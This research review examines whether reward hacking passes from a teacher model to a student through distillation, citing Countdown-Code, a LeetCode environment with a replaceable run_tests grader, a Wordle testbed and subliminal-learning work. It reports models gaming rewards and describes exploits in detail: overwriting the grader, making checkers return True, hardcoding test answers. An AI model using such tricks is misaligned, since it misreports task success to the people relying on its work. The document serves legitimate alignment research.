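# Whether reward hacking passes from a teacher's rollouts to a student, and how to test it cheaply

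## The question and the experiment behind it

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is nearly always a proxy for something harder to measure. For example, a developer might use unit tests to judge whether a program works, or a rater's approval to judge whether an answer is good. If an attempt scores well without doing the task, training reinforces it anyway, so a language model trained on programming exercises may learn to tamper with the tests.

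In distillation, a developer samples responses from one model, the teacher, and trains a second model, the student, to reproduce them. Developers often do this as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. If the teacher has learned to cheat on its reward, some of the cheating may pass to the student along with the skill. Finding out whether and how this happens requires experiments, and testing it exhaustively would be expensive.

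Counting hacks requires both a proxy reward, which drives training, and a true reward, which records whether a response solves the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small environment where a program can compute both exactly. The model receives an arithmetic puzzle (reach a target number, using each of the given numbers once) in one Python file and the checking code in another, and it can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking code returns True. The true reward is 1 if the expression hits the original target under the original rules, and it is never used in training. A hack is a response with proxy reward 1 and true reward 0, so a model that rewrites the checker and also solves the puzzle does not count as hacking.

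### Rollouts, and two ways of training on them

A rollout is one complete response that a model produces for a prompt. Models usually draw each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from the probabilities they compute, so sixteen rollouts on the same programming problem tend to be sixteen different programs.

The plainest way to train a student on a teacher's rollouts is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For a prompt x and a teacher's rollout y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

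L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

Here θ is the student's weights, and p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given everything before it. Training lowers this cross-entropy, averaged over all the rollouts, step by step. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello et al., 2025) distinguishes "hard" distillation, which trains the student on only the teacher's tokens, from "soft" distillation, which uses the teacher's whole probability distribution at each position. SFT on rollouts is hard distillation.

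The formula has no reward term. It gives the same weight to each token in a line that overwrites the grader as to each token in a line that sorts a list, so the student moves towards both.

Unlike SFT, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method, uses the reward. It samples a group of rollouts for one prompt, scores them, and subtracts the group's average score from each score to get that rollout's advantage. Training makes rollouts above the average more likely and those below it less likely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses a close relative of GRPO, whose update is the gradient of a rollout's log-probability multiplied by the rollout's advantage. SFT uses the same gradient with a weight of one. Leaving refinements aside, SFT and reinforcement learning therefore push a student along the same line for any given rollout. SFT always pushes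 towards the rollout, while GRPO can push towards or away from it, and harder or more gently, depending on the advantage.

The methods also differ in where the rollouts come from. On-policy rollouts come from the current version of the model being trained, while off-policy rollouts come from another model. Distillation from a separate teacher is off-policy even when the teacher writes fresh responses for every batch. Ordinary GRPO is on-policy and assigns advantages only to the rollouts in each group, so it can only reinforce behavior, including hacks, that the model already produces.

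### A coding task with a replaceable grader

The running example is a coding environment in which hacks occur. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of short programming exercises. Each prompt states that the solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The prompts contain no invitation to cheat and no statement that the model could replace the function.

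The loophole exists because Python keeps only the latest definition of a name. The environment defines `run_tests()` with the real test cases inside, runs the model's code, and then calls `run_tests()`. If the model's code also defines a function called `run_tests`, the environment calls that function instead and the real tests never run. Some of the model's replacements contain only `pass`, some print results without checking them, and some test only the examples in the problem statement or assert the wrong answers that the model's faulty solution gives.

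The environment gives a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Wong and colleagues sort the responses into five classes, and the rewards for code that compiles are as follows.

| Class of response | Defines its own `run_tests()` | Passes the real tests | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | yes | 3.5 |
| Incorrect | no | no | 0.5 |
| Correct, with attempted hack | yes, and passes it | yes | 3.5 |
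| Reward hack | yes, and passes it | no | 3.5 |
| Attempted hack | yes, but fails it | makes no difference | 0.5 |

A working hack earns the same reward as an honest solution, 3.5, but is much easier to produce. Around the time hacking begins to spread, Qwen3-4B solves about 35% of its problems, so an honest attempt earns about 1.55 on average (0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5), less than half the reward for a working hack. One hack in a group of sixteen rollouts is enough for training to start reinforcing hacking. If the other fifteen fail, the group's average reward is about 0.69, and the hack's advantage before any rescaling is about 2.8.

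The same three researchers released a first version of the environment in December 2025. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its responses. In all the runs they observed with the loophole open, hacks outnumbered correct responses after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. The trained models then hacked in 79% of evaluation rollouts, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also overwrote the grader. The evaluation replaces `run_tests` with other names, such as `verify_answer`, so memorising one string would not explain these figures. Models trained with the loophole closed hacked at a rate of about zero.

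In the 2026 version, Wong and colleagues lengthened the runs to 400 steps and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. Every run without a monitor hacked on the standard problems. On an easier set, only 60% of these runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average, perhaps because more correct responses in each group compete with the hack for reward.

The result is solid within this set-up, but it may not hold in every configuration. One outside user of the first release reproduced the hacking, while another saw almost none under the standard no-intervention setting. Anyone who builds on the environment should first confirm that the model hacks in a run without interventions.

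### What one run costs

A run of the first version takes about three hours on four Nvidia H200 data-centre processors. Each of the 200 steps needs 256 fresh rollouts (16 for each of 16 problems), so the run has to sample and execute 51,200 programs. A run that also records the model's internal activations uses a fifth processor for about three and a half hours and costs around $60.

On smaller hardware the wait is longer. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an adaptation of the environment to a single RTX 6000 card, where a run would have taken more than 40 hours. (The write-up puts the original hardware at four H100s, an older chip; the developers' own figure is four H200s.)

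A single run costs only sixty dollars, but it isn't enough to compare methods because results vary so much between seeds. When the developers tested ways of suppressing the hack, most runs ended at one extreme or the other. Under the same treatment, one seed stayed clean while another reached 40 or 60% hacking. Each method therefore needs several seeds. Even a modest sweep of three methods at four settings, with five seeds for each combination, takes sixty runs, which means 720 GPU-hours on H200s or a hundred days on the single card. Researchers can't simply stop each run early, because a model that looks clean at step 50 may be hacking by step 100.

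The adaptation cut its runs to five hours by adding about four ready-made hacks from a teacher to each batch for the first thirty steps, alongside about 28 of the student's own rollouts. The project also offers a checkpoint to start from, *vGROUT first-hack bootstrap (Qwen3-4B, seed 43)*, saved at step 10, when the student's first hack had just appeared after a warm-up with teacher demonstrations. Both shortcuts save time by showing the student hacks it had not found alone. They therefore rely on transfer from a teacher, which is a problem if the experiment is meant to study transfer.

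### Three meanings of transfer

Transfer here happens through training on the teacher's rollouts, which changes the student's weights. Two other phenomena have similar names. Tiapkin and colleagues use "teacher hacking" to describe a student that keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the true distribution, which the teacher only approximates. This requires neither a reward nor an exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies hacks that spread between agents through shared code, memory and plans, without any training of the agents that pick them up. In one of its tests, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in about 85% of its submissions after reading ten submissions from a hacking agent.

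Even with those set aside, saying that a hack "transferred" could mean that the student hacks immediately, that it hacks only after later reinforcement learning, or that it hacks in ways and settings the teacher's rollouts never covered. A student can show one of these without the others, so each needs its own measurement.

Immediate transfer is the easiest to check. Straight after distillation, a researcher gives the student evaluation problems with the loophole open and counts the hacks. In the `run_tests` environment, the untrained model hacks or attempts to hack in only 0.09% of rollouts. Ten rollouts on each of the 238 problems in the 2026 test set would give about two hacks or attempts at that rate, so a student that hacks even 2% of the time would stand out. The researcher also needs a control student trained on honest solutions, since any fine-tuning may change how often a model writes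 its own test function. Attempts are worth counting separately, because a student that overwrites the grader in every response but solves every problem has a hack rate of zero on the strict definition, even though it has plainly learned something from its teacher.

Delayed transfer is hacking that is absent after distillation but emerges during later reinforcement learning (RL). Khalifa and colleagues found it in Countdown-Code, where it appeared within 100 RL steps. Measuring the distilled student's hack rate before this training cannot reveal it. To detect it, the researcher has to run RL with the loophole open from both the distilled student and a control that never saw the teacher's hacks, then compare the two.

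In the `run_tests` environment, comparing final hack rates is nearly useless because Qwen3-4B ends up hacking on the standard problems even without a teacher. The step at which hacking begins can still differ. On the easier problems, the share of seeds that hack can differ too, but ten seeds per side is a small sample. Even a result of ten hacking runs out of ten against six out of ten could be chance (a two-sided exact test gives p ≈ 0.09). Countdown-Code is better suited to comparing the share of seeds that hack, since six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone did not learn to hack.

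Transfer in the widest sense includes new exploits and new environments. Testing for it requires tasks with a different loophole, and often a different way of detecting hacks. Khalifa and colleagues moved their models from the number puzzle to coding problems from HumanEval and LeetCode. They showed the models up to three tests per problem, hid the rest, and had another language model flag solutions that copied answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values to pass them. Such a detector makes mistakes that exact scoring does not, so a small rise in flagged solutions may reflect the detector's errors more than the student's behavior. The changed function names in the `run_tests` evaluation are a much weaker test of breadth. They show that the habit persists when the grader is renamed, but the loophole stays the same.

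## Training on rollouts that show the hack

When a teacher's rollouts contain the hack, supervised fine-tuning teaches it to the student like any other behavior in the rollouts. In the environment with the replaceable grader, a response can end after the solution or go on to define its own `run_tests`. Most of the difference between a hack and an honest response is in whether it starts that definition, because the rest of the hack is easy to predict from its first few tokens.

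The training signal is strongest at the fork too. At every position, the student converts token scores into probabilities. Training on a demonstration pushes up the score of the demonstrated token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the student already gives that token. If the student gives a probability of 0.001 to opening a new `run_tests`, the strength is 0.999. If it then gives 0.95 to the next token of the function header, the strength is only 0.05.

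Each honest demonstration that reaches the same decision point lowers the hacking token's score with a push of size p, the student's probability of choosing that token. If a share q of the demonstrations at that point contain the hack, the average push is q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p, which is zero when p equals q. A student that fits its data well will therefore hack about as often as its teacher did in the same context.

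Many teachers cheat only when they are stuck, so their hacking demonstrations open with failed attempts, and the student learns to hack after failing. A weaker student fails more often than its teacher, so it could also hack more often. This is an inference from the loss function, not a measured result.

### Countdown-Code: about 187 hacks in 15,599 traces

In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 responses to the number puzzle from the teacher, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, along with summaries of its reasoning. Nobody asked o4-mini to cheat, but when it could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the checking function or made it return True.

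The researchers then kept only the responses with a proxy reward of 1, a common way to clean synthetic data. Of the 15,599 responses left, about 1.2% (roughly 187) were hacks. The filter could not remove any hacks, because a hack has a proxy reward of 1 by definition. It slightly raised their share by discarding other responses.

Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned the other six models on the filtered responses for five epochs (full passes through the data), then ran GRPO on the proxy reward plus a basic formatting reward. All six began GRPO with hack rates near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then peaked at 80 to 90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3% of its responses when it always chose the most probable token and in 85.0% when it sampled at a temperature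 of 1. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout.

Fine-tuning on o4-mini's responses changes a student in many ways, so these runs alone do not prove that the 187 hacks caused the hacking. A control on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives much stronger evidence that they did. Hacking stayed near zero when the hacks were removed before fine-tuning and the student then went through the same reinforcement learning.

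The students also picked up their teacher's way of cheating. In one sample, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It tries some combinations, reports that it failed, and makes the checking function accept any answer. Nearly all of this model's hacks disabled the checker. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without a teacher, never modified the checker. Instead, it changed the target number to one it could reach, and in about 7% of its hacks it also changed the given numbers. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations taught a specific exploit as well as a tendency to cheat. This is plausible, though the two models also differ in size.

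### Why the hacking appears later

Even a 1% hack rate, low enough to look harmless in an evaluation, gives GRPO many hacks to reinforce. The Countdown-Code runs used a batch size of 32 and eight rollouts per problem. If the batch size counts problems, each step drew 256 responses, and a student hacking at 1.2% would produce about three hacks per step. A student that hacked once in 10,000 responses would produce about one hack every 40 steps.

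*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) directly tests the link between demonstrations and starting rates. Its grader is a language model that accepts some worthless answers, such as the bare phrase "Thought process:". Before GRPO, the experimenters fine-tuned each model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by strings from 14 families of such hacks. They varied each family's dose between runs. In every starting model, families with larger doses had higher measured frequencies, as the balance between p and q predicts. The expected number of rewarded hacks from a family at each GRPO step is the number of responses, times the family's frequency, times the rate at which the grader accepts it.

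It is less clear how well the starting hack rate predicts later hacking. Prime Intellect, a company that trains models with reinforcement learning, built tasks with hidden keyword rewards and found that a hack's baseline frequency can predict whether it emerges. *SimHack* (2026), by contrast, describes models that started with a higher hack rate but took substantially longer to become dominated by hacking. Changing the curriculum, the number of rollouts or the learning rate also markedly altered the course of hacking, even when the starting model was the same. These findings are compatible if the starting rate mostly determines how soon rewarded hacks appear, while the rest of the training setup determines how quickly they become more frequent.

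There may be no delay if the demonstrations contain enough hacks. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a fine-tuned model passed the verifier in 69.5% of its responses but was correct in only 30.5%, so about 39% of its responses were hacks before reinforcement learning began. After only 320 sampled responses, GRPO had raised the pass rate to 99.4% and cut correctness to 2.2%. The pass rate rose and correctness fell in all five seeds, and a second fine-tuning mixture gave similar results.

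### How many hacks the student needs to see

Some students in Countdown-Code may not have learned to hack because their training data contained too few hacks. To test this, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 demonstrations each, in which 5, 10 or 20% were hacks. They replaced honest responses with hacks one for one, so the amount of training stayed the same. The table gives approximate hack rates after reinforcement learning.

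| Student | No demonstrations | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | did not learn to hack | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | did not learn to hack | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60% | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, hacking rose most slowly at the 5% dose. For Llama-3.2-3B, the dose changed only how fast hacking rose, but for the two Qwen models it also changed the level at which hacking settled. Raising the dose from 10% to 20% made little difference to the final rates.

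Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60% of its responses after reinforcement learning alone, but in only 19% when it had first been trained on 2,000 demonstrations, 100 of which were hacks. The most likely explanation is that the 1,900 honest demonstrations taught it to solve the puzzle, so it had less to gain from cheating. If so, distillation from a teacher that sometimes cheats can make a student hack less than it would have without a teacher.

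The share of hacks also seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% when trained on the full set of 15,599, which included about 187 hacks, but reached about 80% when trained on a set of 2,000 with 100 hacks. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning, in which a fixed number of poisoned samples was enough regardless of dataset size. But the full set also contained about eight times as many honest demonstrations. Llama-3.2-3B may have stayed below 20% because the hacks were diluted or because it had become better at the puzzle, and the comparison cannot show which.

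### Model family, size and honest ability

At the 1.2% dose, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked heavily while the 3B and 4B models hacked little. The difference could come from model size or from the training method. Khalifa and colleagues trained every model of 7B or more with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, but updated all the weights of the smaller models. The results at higher doses show that small models can also learn to hack.

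Model family doesn't predict susceptibility well either. Llama-3.1-8B did not pick up the hack at a dose of 1.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B did in the experiment with higher doses, which did not include Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B's hack rate stayed below 20% in Countdown-Code even after training on rollouts in which a teacher cheated, yet in the `run_tests` environment it hacks without a teacher. Susceptibility seems to depend on the combination of model and task.

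A student's ability to solve the task honestly can also slow the hack down, because better solving narrows the gap in reward between an honest attempt and a hack. But only a near-perfect solver closes that gap, and honest ability offers no lasting protection while the hack still earns more reward. The Countdown-Code curves fit this account. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, hacking set in when the true reward stopped rising. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, the true reward fell as hacking spread, so hacks replaced honest solutions that these models could already find.

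### The Wordle testbed

In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, reinforcement learning failed to produce a lasting hack and imitation succeeded. The student is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, playing Wordle with a closed list of 156 words. After each guess, a green tile marks a letter in the right place and a yellow tile marks a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The true score is higher the sooner the model finds the word. The most exploitable proxy that the author allowed pays more for yellow tiles than for green ones, so a player can collect reward by avoiding the answer. A trained model counts as a hacker if its proxy score has risen and its true score has fallen relative to the starting model. (This judges a model's average play, whereas Countdown-Code labels each response.)

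The author tried seven times to use GRPO to train a model that hacks its reward. The starting model had already learned from a rule-based solver and won 57.5% of its games. Under two of the flawed proxies, it got better at the game instead of learning to hack, winning 66.5% and 68.0%. This happened because exploiting the proxy earned only about 0.03 to 0.04 more reward than normal play, as a calculation using the secret words showed.

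The author then added up the reward over all turns, so that longer games earned more, and the advantage of cheating grew to about 1.2. This time the model did begin to drag out its games, which averaged six turns at one point in training but were back to 3.75 by the end. A last attempt, which removed the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, also failed. It is unclear why the model abandoned a strategy that earned so much more reward. But the runs were short, so these seven failures do not show that reinforcement learning could never have produced the hack. At eight games per group, the number the author used for the honest policy, 100 groups make 800 games, whereas one run of the first `run_tests` environment had 51,200 programs.

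Imitation also failed at first. The starting model played twelve games on each of 120 words and was then fine-tuned on the three games per word with the highest total proxy score. The proxy score fell from 0.391 to 0.365, and the true score fell from 0.253 to 0.172. Selecting by total score had favored long games, many of which are just badly played.

The next teacher was a short program. It scored every possible guess by its expected yellow-tile reward, subtracted 0.3 if the guess might be the answer, and sampled moves at random, favoring high scores. The first student to learn from it won only 21.3% of its games, but its proxy score fell 0.002 short of the required level. It had learned to avoid the answer without learning which words earn the most.

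The teacher's temperature, which controls how strongly it prefers high scores, explains this failure. Under the usual formula, a teacher picks a guess with probability proportional to exp(score / temperature). At a temperature of 0.05, the penalty of 0.3 makes a safe guess about 400 times as likely as an equally good one that might end the game. A typical difference of 0.02 in expected yellow-tile reward makes the better word only 1.5 times as likely. The demonstrations therefore clearly showed the teacher avoiding guesses that might end the game, but barely showed its preference for words with a higher expected yellow-tile reward. At a temperature of 0.01, the better word is about 7 times as likely, and students of that teacher did become hackers.

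| Model | Games won | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.0% | 0.245 | 0.390 |
| HF-lite (4,000 examples, one epoch) | 24.0% | 0.101 | 0.442 |
| HF (16,000 examples, two epochs) | 12.5% | 0.047 | 0.521 |
| HL3 (teacher cheats for five turns) | 52.0% | 0.141 | 0.522 |
| HL5 (teacher cheats for about four and a half turns) | 64.5% | 0.207 | 0.527 |

The rows do not all come from the same evaluation, so small differences between them mean little. Still, HF-lite and HF learned from the same teacher, and more imitation led to more hacking. HL3 and HL5 learned from a teacher that collects yellow tiles at first and then plays to win. HL5 wins more games than the starting model but takes longer per game, so it would look like an improvement to anyone who tracked only the win rate.

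The HL5 result is also the least certain of the four. Its true score fell by only 0.038, and on individual words it did better than the starting model about as often as it did worse. An earlier student seemed to lose 0.051, but two repetitions on a fixed list of words gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the claim. HL5 was tested with the better evaluation, but the whole study uses a single seed. The large effects in HF and HF-lite are firmer evidence that imitation can teach a hack that reinforcement learning had not kept.

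### From the demonstrated hack to other behavior

A student may also cheat in ways that its teacher never showed. Khalifa and colleagues tested models on ordinary programming problems and found that they also cheated more often there after distillation and reinforcement learning on the number puzzle. The table gives the share of solutions passing the visible tests that were cheats.

| Student | HumanEval, before training | HumanEval, after both stages | LeetCode, after both stages |
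|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | not stated | 17% | 10% |

On these problems, the models wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into their code. One HumanEval problem asks for a number's largest divisor other than itself. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returns 1 and added a comment that this makes the test pass. The puzzle data contained no examples of that trick, so Khalifa and colleagues infer that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit the proxy.

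Reinforcement learning seems to account for much of this spread. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on HumanEval was still 3% after distillation and reached 17% only after GRPO. Larger penalties for hacking during GRPO on the puzzle lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on HumanEval from 38 to 15%. The language model that flagged hacks had only moderate to substantial agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the large increases on HumanEval are more reliable than the smaller ones on LeetCode.

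School of Reward Hacks, a dataset that Taylor, Chua and colleagues published in 2025, tests a much wider kind of spread. *RH-Detect* (2026) describes it as a set of short language and coding tasks whose prompts name an exploitable measure of quality. A prompt might ask for an essay and say that it will be graded by the number of keywords. Each task comes with one response that games the measure and another that attempts the task honestly. The hacks are harmless in themselves, and they make up most or all of the training data, unlike the trace amounts in Countdown-Code.

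Models fine-tuned on the gaming responses can show "emergent misalignment", in which training on one bad behavior leads to bad behavior in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reproduces the effect and describes its size as nontrivial. The worry is smaller for a coding environment, since Taylor and colleagues saw no emergent misalignment in models that they trained on the coding hacks alone. Similarly, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model that learned to hack without demonstrations exploited particular situations and sometimes found new exploits in new environments, but it did not become broadly misaligned.

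Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, mixed School of Reward Hacks with ordinary instruction data, with hacks making up 5, 10, 50 or 90% of the mix. They scored the resulting models with linear probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activations. As the share of hacks grew, the score rose almost steadily in Falcon3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but levelled off at high shares in Qwen2.5-7B. The share of hacks clearly affects the model's activations, but the score is a weak measure of how often the model hacks, because the researchers trained the probes to tell a model trained only on hacks from one trained only on ordinary data, and those two datasets also differ in subject and style.

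### Knowing how to hack and being inclined to

A student can learn how an exploit works without becoming inclined to use it. An experimenter can separate the two by measuring hacking with and without a prompt that asks for exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* does this with a library of coding problems that have 26 types of flawed verifier. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit, then tested them on the other 13.

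After training on similar demonstrations, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, both found about 35% of the exploits when the prompt asked for them. Without the request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3-32B exploited less than 5%. An evaluation without the request would therefore have suggested that the training had barely affected Qwen3-32B. EleutherAI suspects that a low tendency to hack unprompted also explains why smaller Qwen3 models learned to hack so slowly in its reinforcement-learning runs.

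In a further experiment, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on exploits, with four examples per step, and measured a hack rate of 0.03% after one step, 6.6% after 44 and 61% after 228. EleutherAI describes the tested exploits as absent from the training data but also says that training used the test split, so the figures may not measure generalisation. The early hacks looked like accidents of ordinary coding, and deliberate ones became common later. At step 15, the model's reasoning contained no word such as "exploit" or "bypass" in 62.5% of the successful hacks, compared with 16.7% at step 44.

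Training prompts can also make a hack depend on a particular request. In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with a prompt that described the loophole, and the students hacked in nearly all their responses. When the description was removed at test time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B almost stopped hacking. They could still hack, but training had made the behavior depend on the prompt. This technique, called inoculation prompting, also lowered the true reward early in training, and the reward only partly recovered.

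A model can learn about hacks from documents, without seeing demonstrations. EleutherAI made *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci* by training Qwen3-8B on about 73,000 documents, some of which described how its verifiers can be exploited, and then restoring the model's ability to chat and write code. When asked to hack, the resulting model succeeded in 2.1% of its attempts, compared with 0.9% for the original, and nearly all its exploits were of three types that the original already used. Under GRPO, its exploit rate rose to nearly 100% within tens of steps on problem sets where those three types were common, but not on sets where they were rare.

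## Training on rollouts from which the hack has been removed

The obvious precaution is to delete the hacks before training. This worked in the Countdown-Code control, but it requires filtering on the true reward rather than the proxy.

The remaining responses still come from a model that hacks, and they may carry traces of that. Some traces are readable, such as a remark in the model's reasoning about which tests the code has to pass, and a stricter filter can remove these. Statistical traces are slight shifts in how often ordinary words or numbers appear. They mean nothing to a reader, but they may still make a closely related student more like its teacher. Filtering by meaning may not help against them at all, but using a student from a different model family might.

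### Honest answers with hack-minded reasoning

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received coding problems whose prompts listed the test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct function fails the wrong test, so the model could pass every test only by writing in a special case. The system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the task) told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. Another language model, acting as judge, classified 28% of the responses as hacks.

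The experimenters then drew ten responses per problem, kept honest ones and checked the results by hand, finding two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The remaining 146 responses each contained some reasoning followed by honest code. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o-mini on these responses with the system prompt still in place, and another with the prompt removed. They call removing the prompt re-contextualization.

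On new problems from the same source, the copy trained with the prompt hacked less than the original model. The copy trained without the prompt hacked significantly more than the original, although it had learned only from honest answers. The experimenters had already seen this effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model chooses between an honest and a special-cased solution, which rules out judge errors.

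They also report that re-contextualized training on honest responses produced nearly as much hacking as standard training on only hacks. This comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because standard training kept the prompt that asks for hacks, so the model could learn to obey that prompt. When the prompt was left out of training, training on hacks produced more hacking than training on honest responses.

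The student probably picks up the hacking from the reasoning in the rollouts. In a later count, about 50% of the reasoning traces contained a mention of a test case, 32% contained a stated intention to pass the tests, and 20% contained a remark that one of the tests was incorrect. In one response, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers. The reasoning includes the observation that a test expects 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, and the idea of adding a conditional to get round this, but the final function is correct. Most responses show less sign of hacking. The experimenters drew ten at random and judged seven innocent.

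Training on rollouts from which the hack has been removed can push the hack rate both up and down. Let r be the share of responses in which the model thinks about passing the tests, and h the share of those that end in a hack. If the model rarely hacks otherwise, its hack rate is about r × h. Training on honest answers lowers h, but training on reasoning about the tests can raise r. In an invented example, if r rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and h falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the hack rate rises from 5% to 9%. If the model already thinks about the tests in most responses, r can't rise much, so the hack rate should fall.

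The results on other OpenAI models fit this account. The experimenters trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 on GPT-4o-mini's responses. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in the other two, which already hacked a lot before this training. In every model, training without the prompt still led to more hacking than training with it. The experimenters conclude that the effect is not purely statistical, because a purely statistical trace should not have worked on different base models. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a statistical trace may have added to it.

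Training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be a more direct test. The experimenters agreed that it would be valuable but had not run it. The filter may also have created some of the effect. On problems where the model tends to hack, the honest responses that pass the filter are more likely to be ones in which it considered the hack but didn't use it. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this bias, because fewer problems drop out, but doesn't remove it.

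Filtering has failed similarly with agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a teacher with an unsafe habit performed safe tasks where the habit had no use. A student trained on records of those tasks still acquired the teacher's preference for the unsafe action, even though the records had passed through strict keyword filters. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), an agent's records still induced misalignment after the harmful actions were removed. The signal may lie in the wording or order of the tool calls, but the experiments do not show which.

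### Subliminal learning

To rule out readable traces, a researcher can choose training data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) did this with lists of numbers. The researchers prompted or fine-tuned a teacher model to have a trait, such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue number sequences. They filtered out every answer that broke a strict numerical format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. This student's preference for owls rose substantially. Students trained on lists from a teacher without the trait served as controls.

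The effect also appeared with other animals, with trees, and with code or written reasoning in place of numbers. In the case closest to reward hacking, the teacher had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. Cloud and colleagues had it solve problems with written reasoning and kept only the correct responses whose reasoning looked aligned. Students trained on these responses still became misaligned, while the controls did not.

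Neither language-model classifiers nor researchers reading the data could reliably find the traits in it. Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5, which also suggests that the data had no hidden meaning. If the numbers had some general association with owls, both students should have been able to learn it. Traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

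### Why imitation pulls a related student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also prove that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation moves the student towards the teacher, whatever inputs the training uses. A first-order version of the proof takes only a few lines. It follows the algebra that *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses for a vector added to a model's activations, but with the weights in place of the vector.

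Let the student start at weights θ₀ and the teacher be at θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. At one position in a text, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the student's token scores with respect to its weights. The teacher's scores then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If p₀ and p_T are the student's and teacher's token probabilities,

p_T − p₀ ≈ ΛJΔ, where Λ = diag(p₀) − p₀p₀ᵀ

One step of gradient descent on the cross-entropy moves the student's weights in the direction

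Jᵀ(p_T − p₀) ≈ JᵀΛJΔ = FΔ

The matrix F = JᵀΛJ is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the output probabilities. To see whether the step goes with or against the teacher's update, take its inner product with Δ:

Δ · FΔ = (JΔ)ᵀΛ(JΔ) = Var(JΔ) ≥ 0

The variance is that of the score changes in JΔ, with each token weighted by the student's probability for it. A variance cannot be negative, and neither can an average of variances over many positions. The argument assumes nothing about the inputs, so it applies to number lists as well as coding problems. The product is zero only if the teacher's update changes every token score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

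The derivation requires a shared starting point because it expands the teacher's scores around the student's weights. If the two models' weights are unrelated, the teacher's scores do not differ from the student's by JΔ for any small Δ, so the first step of the derivation fails.

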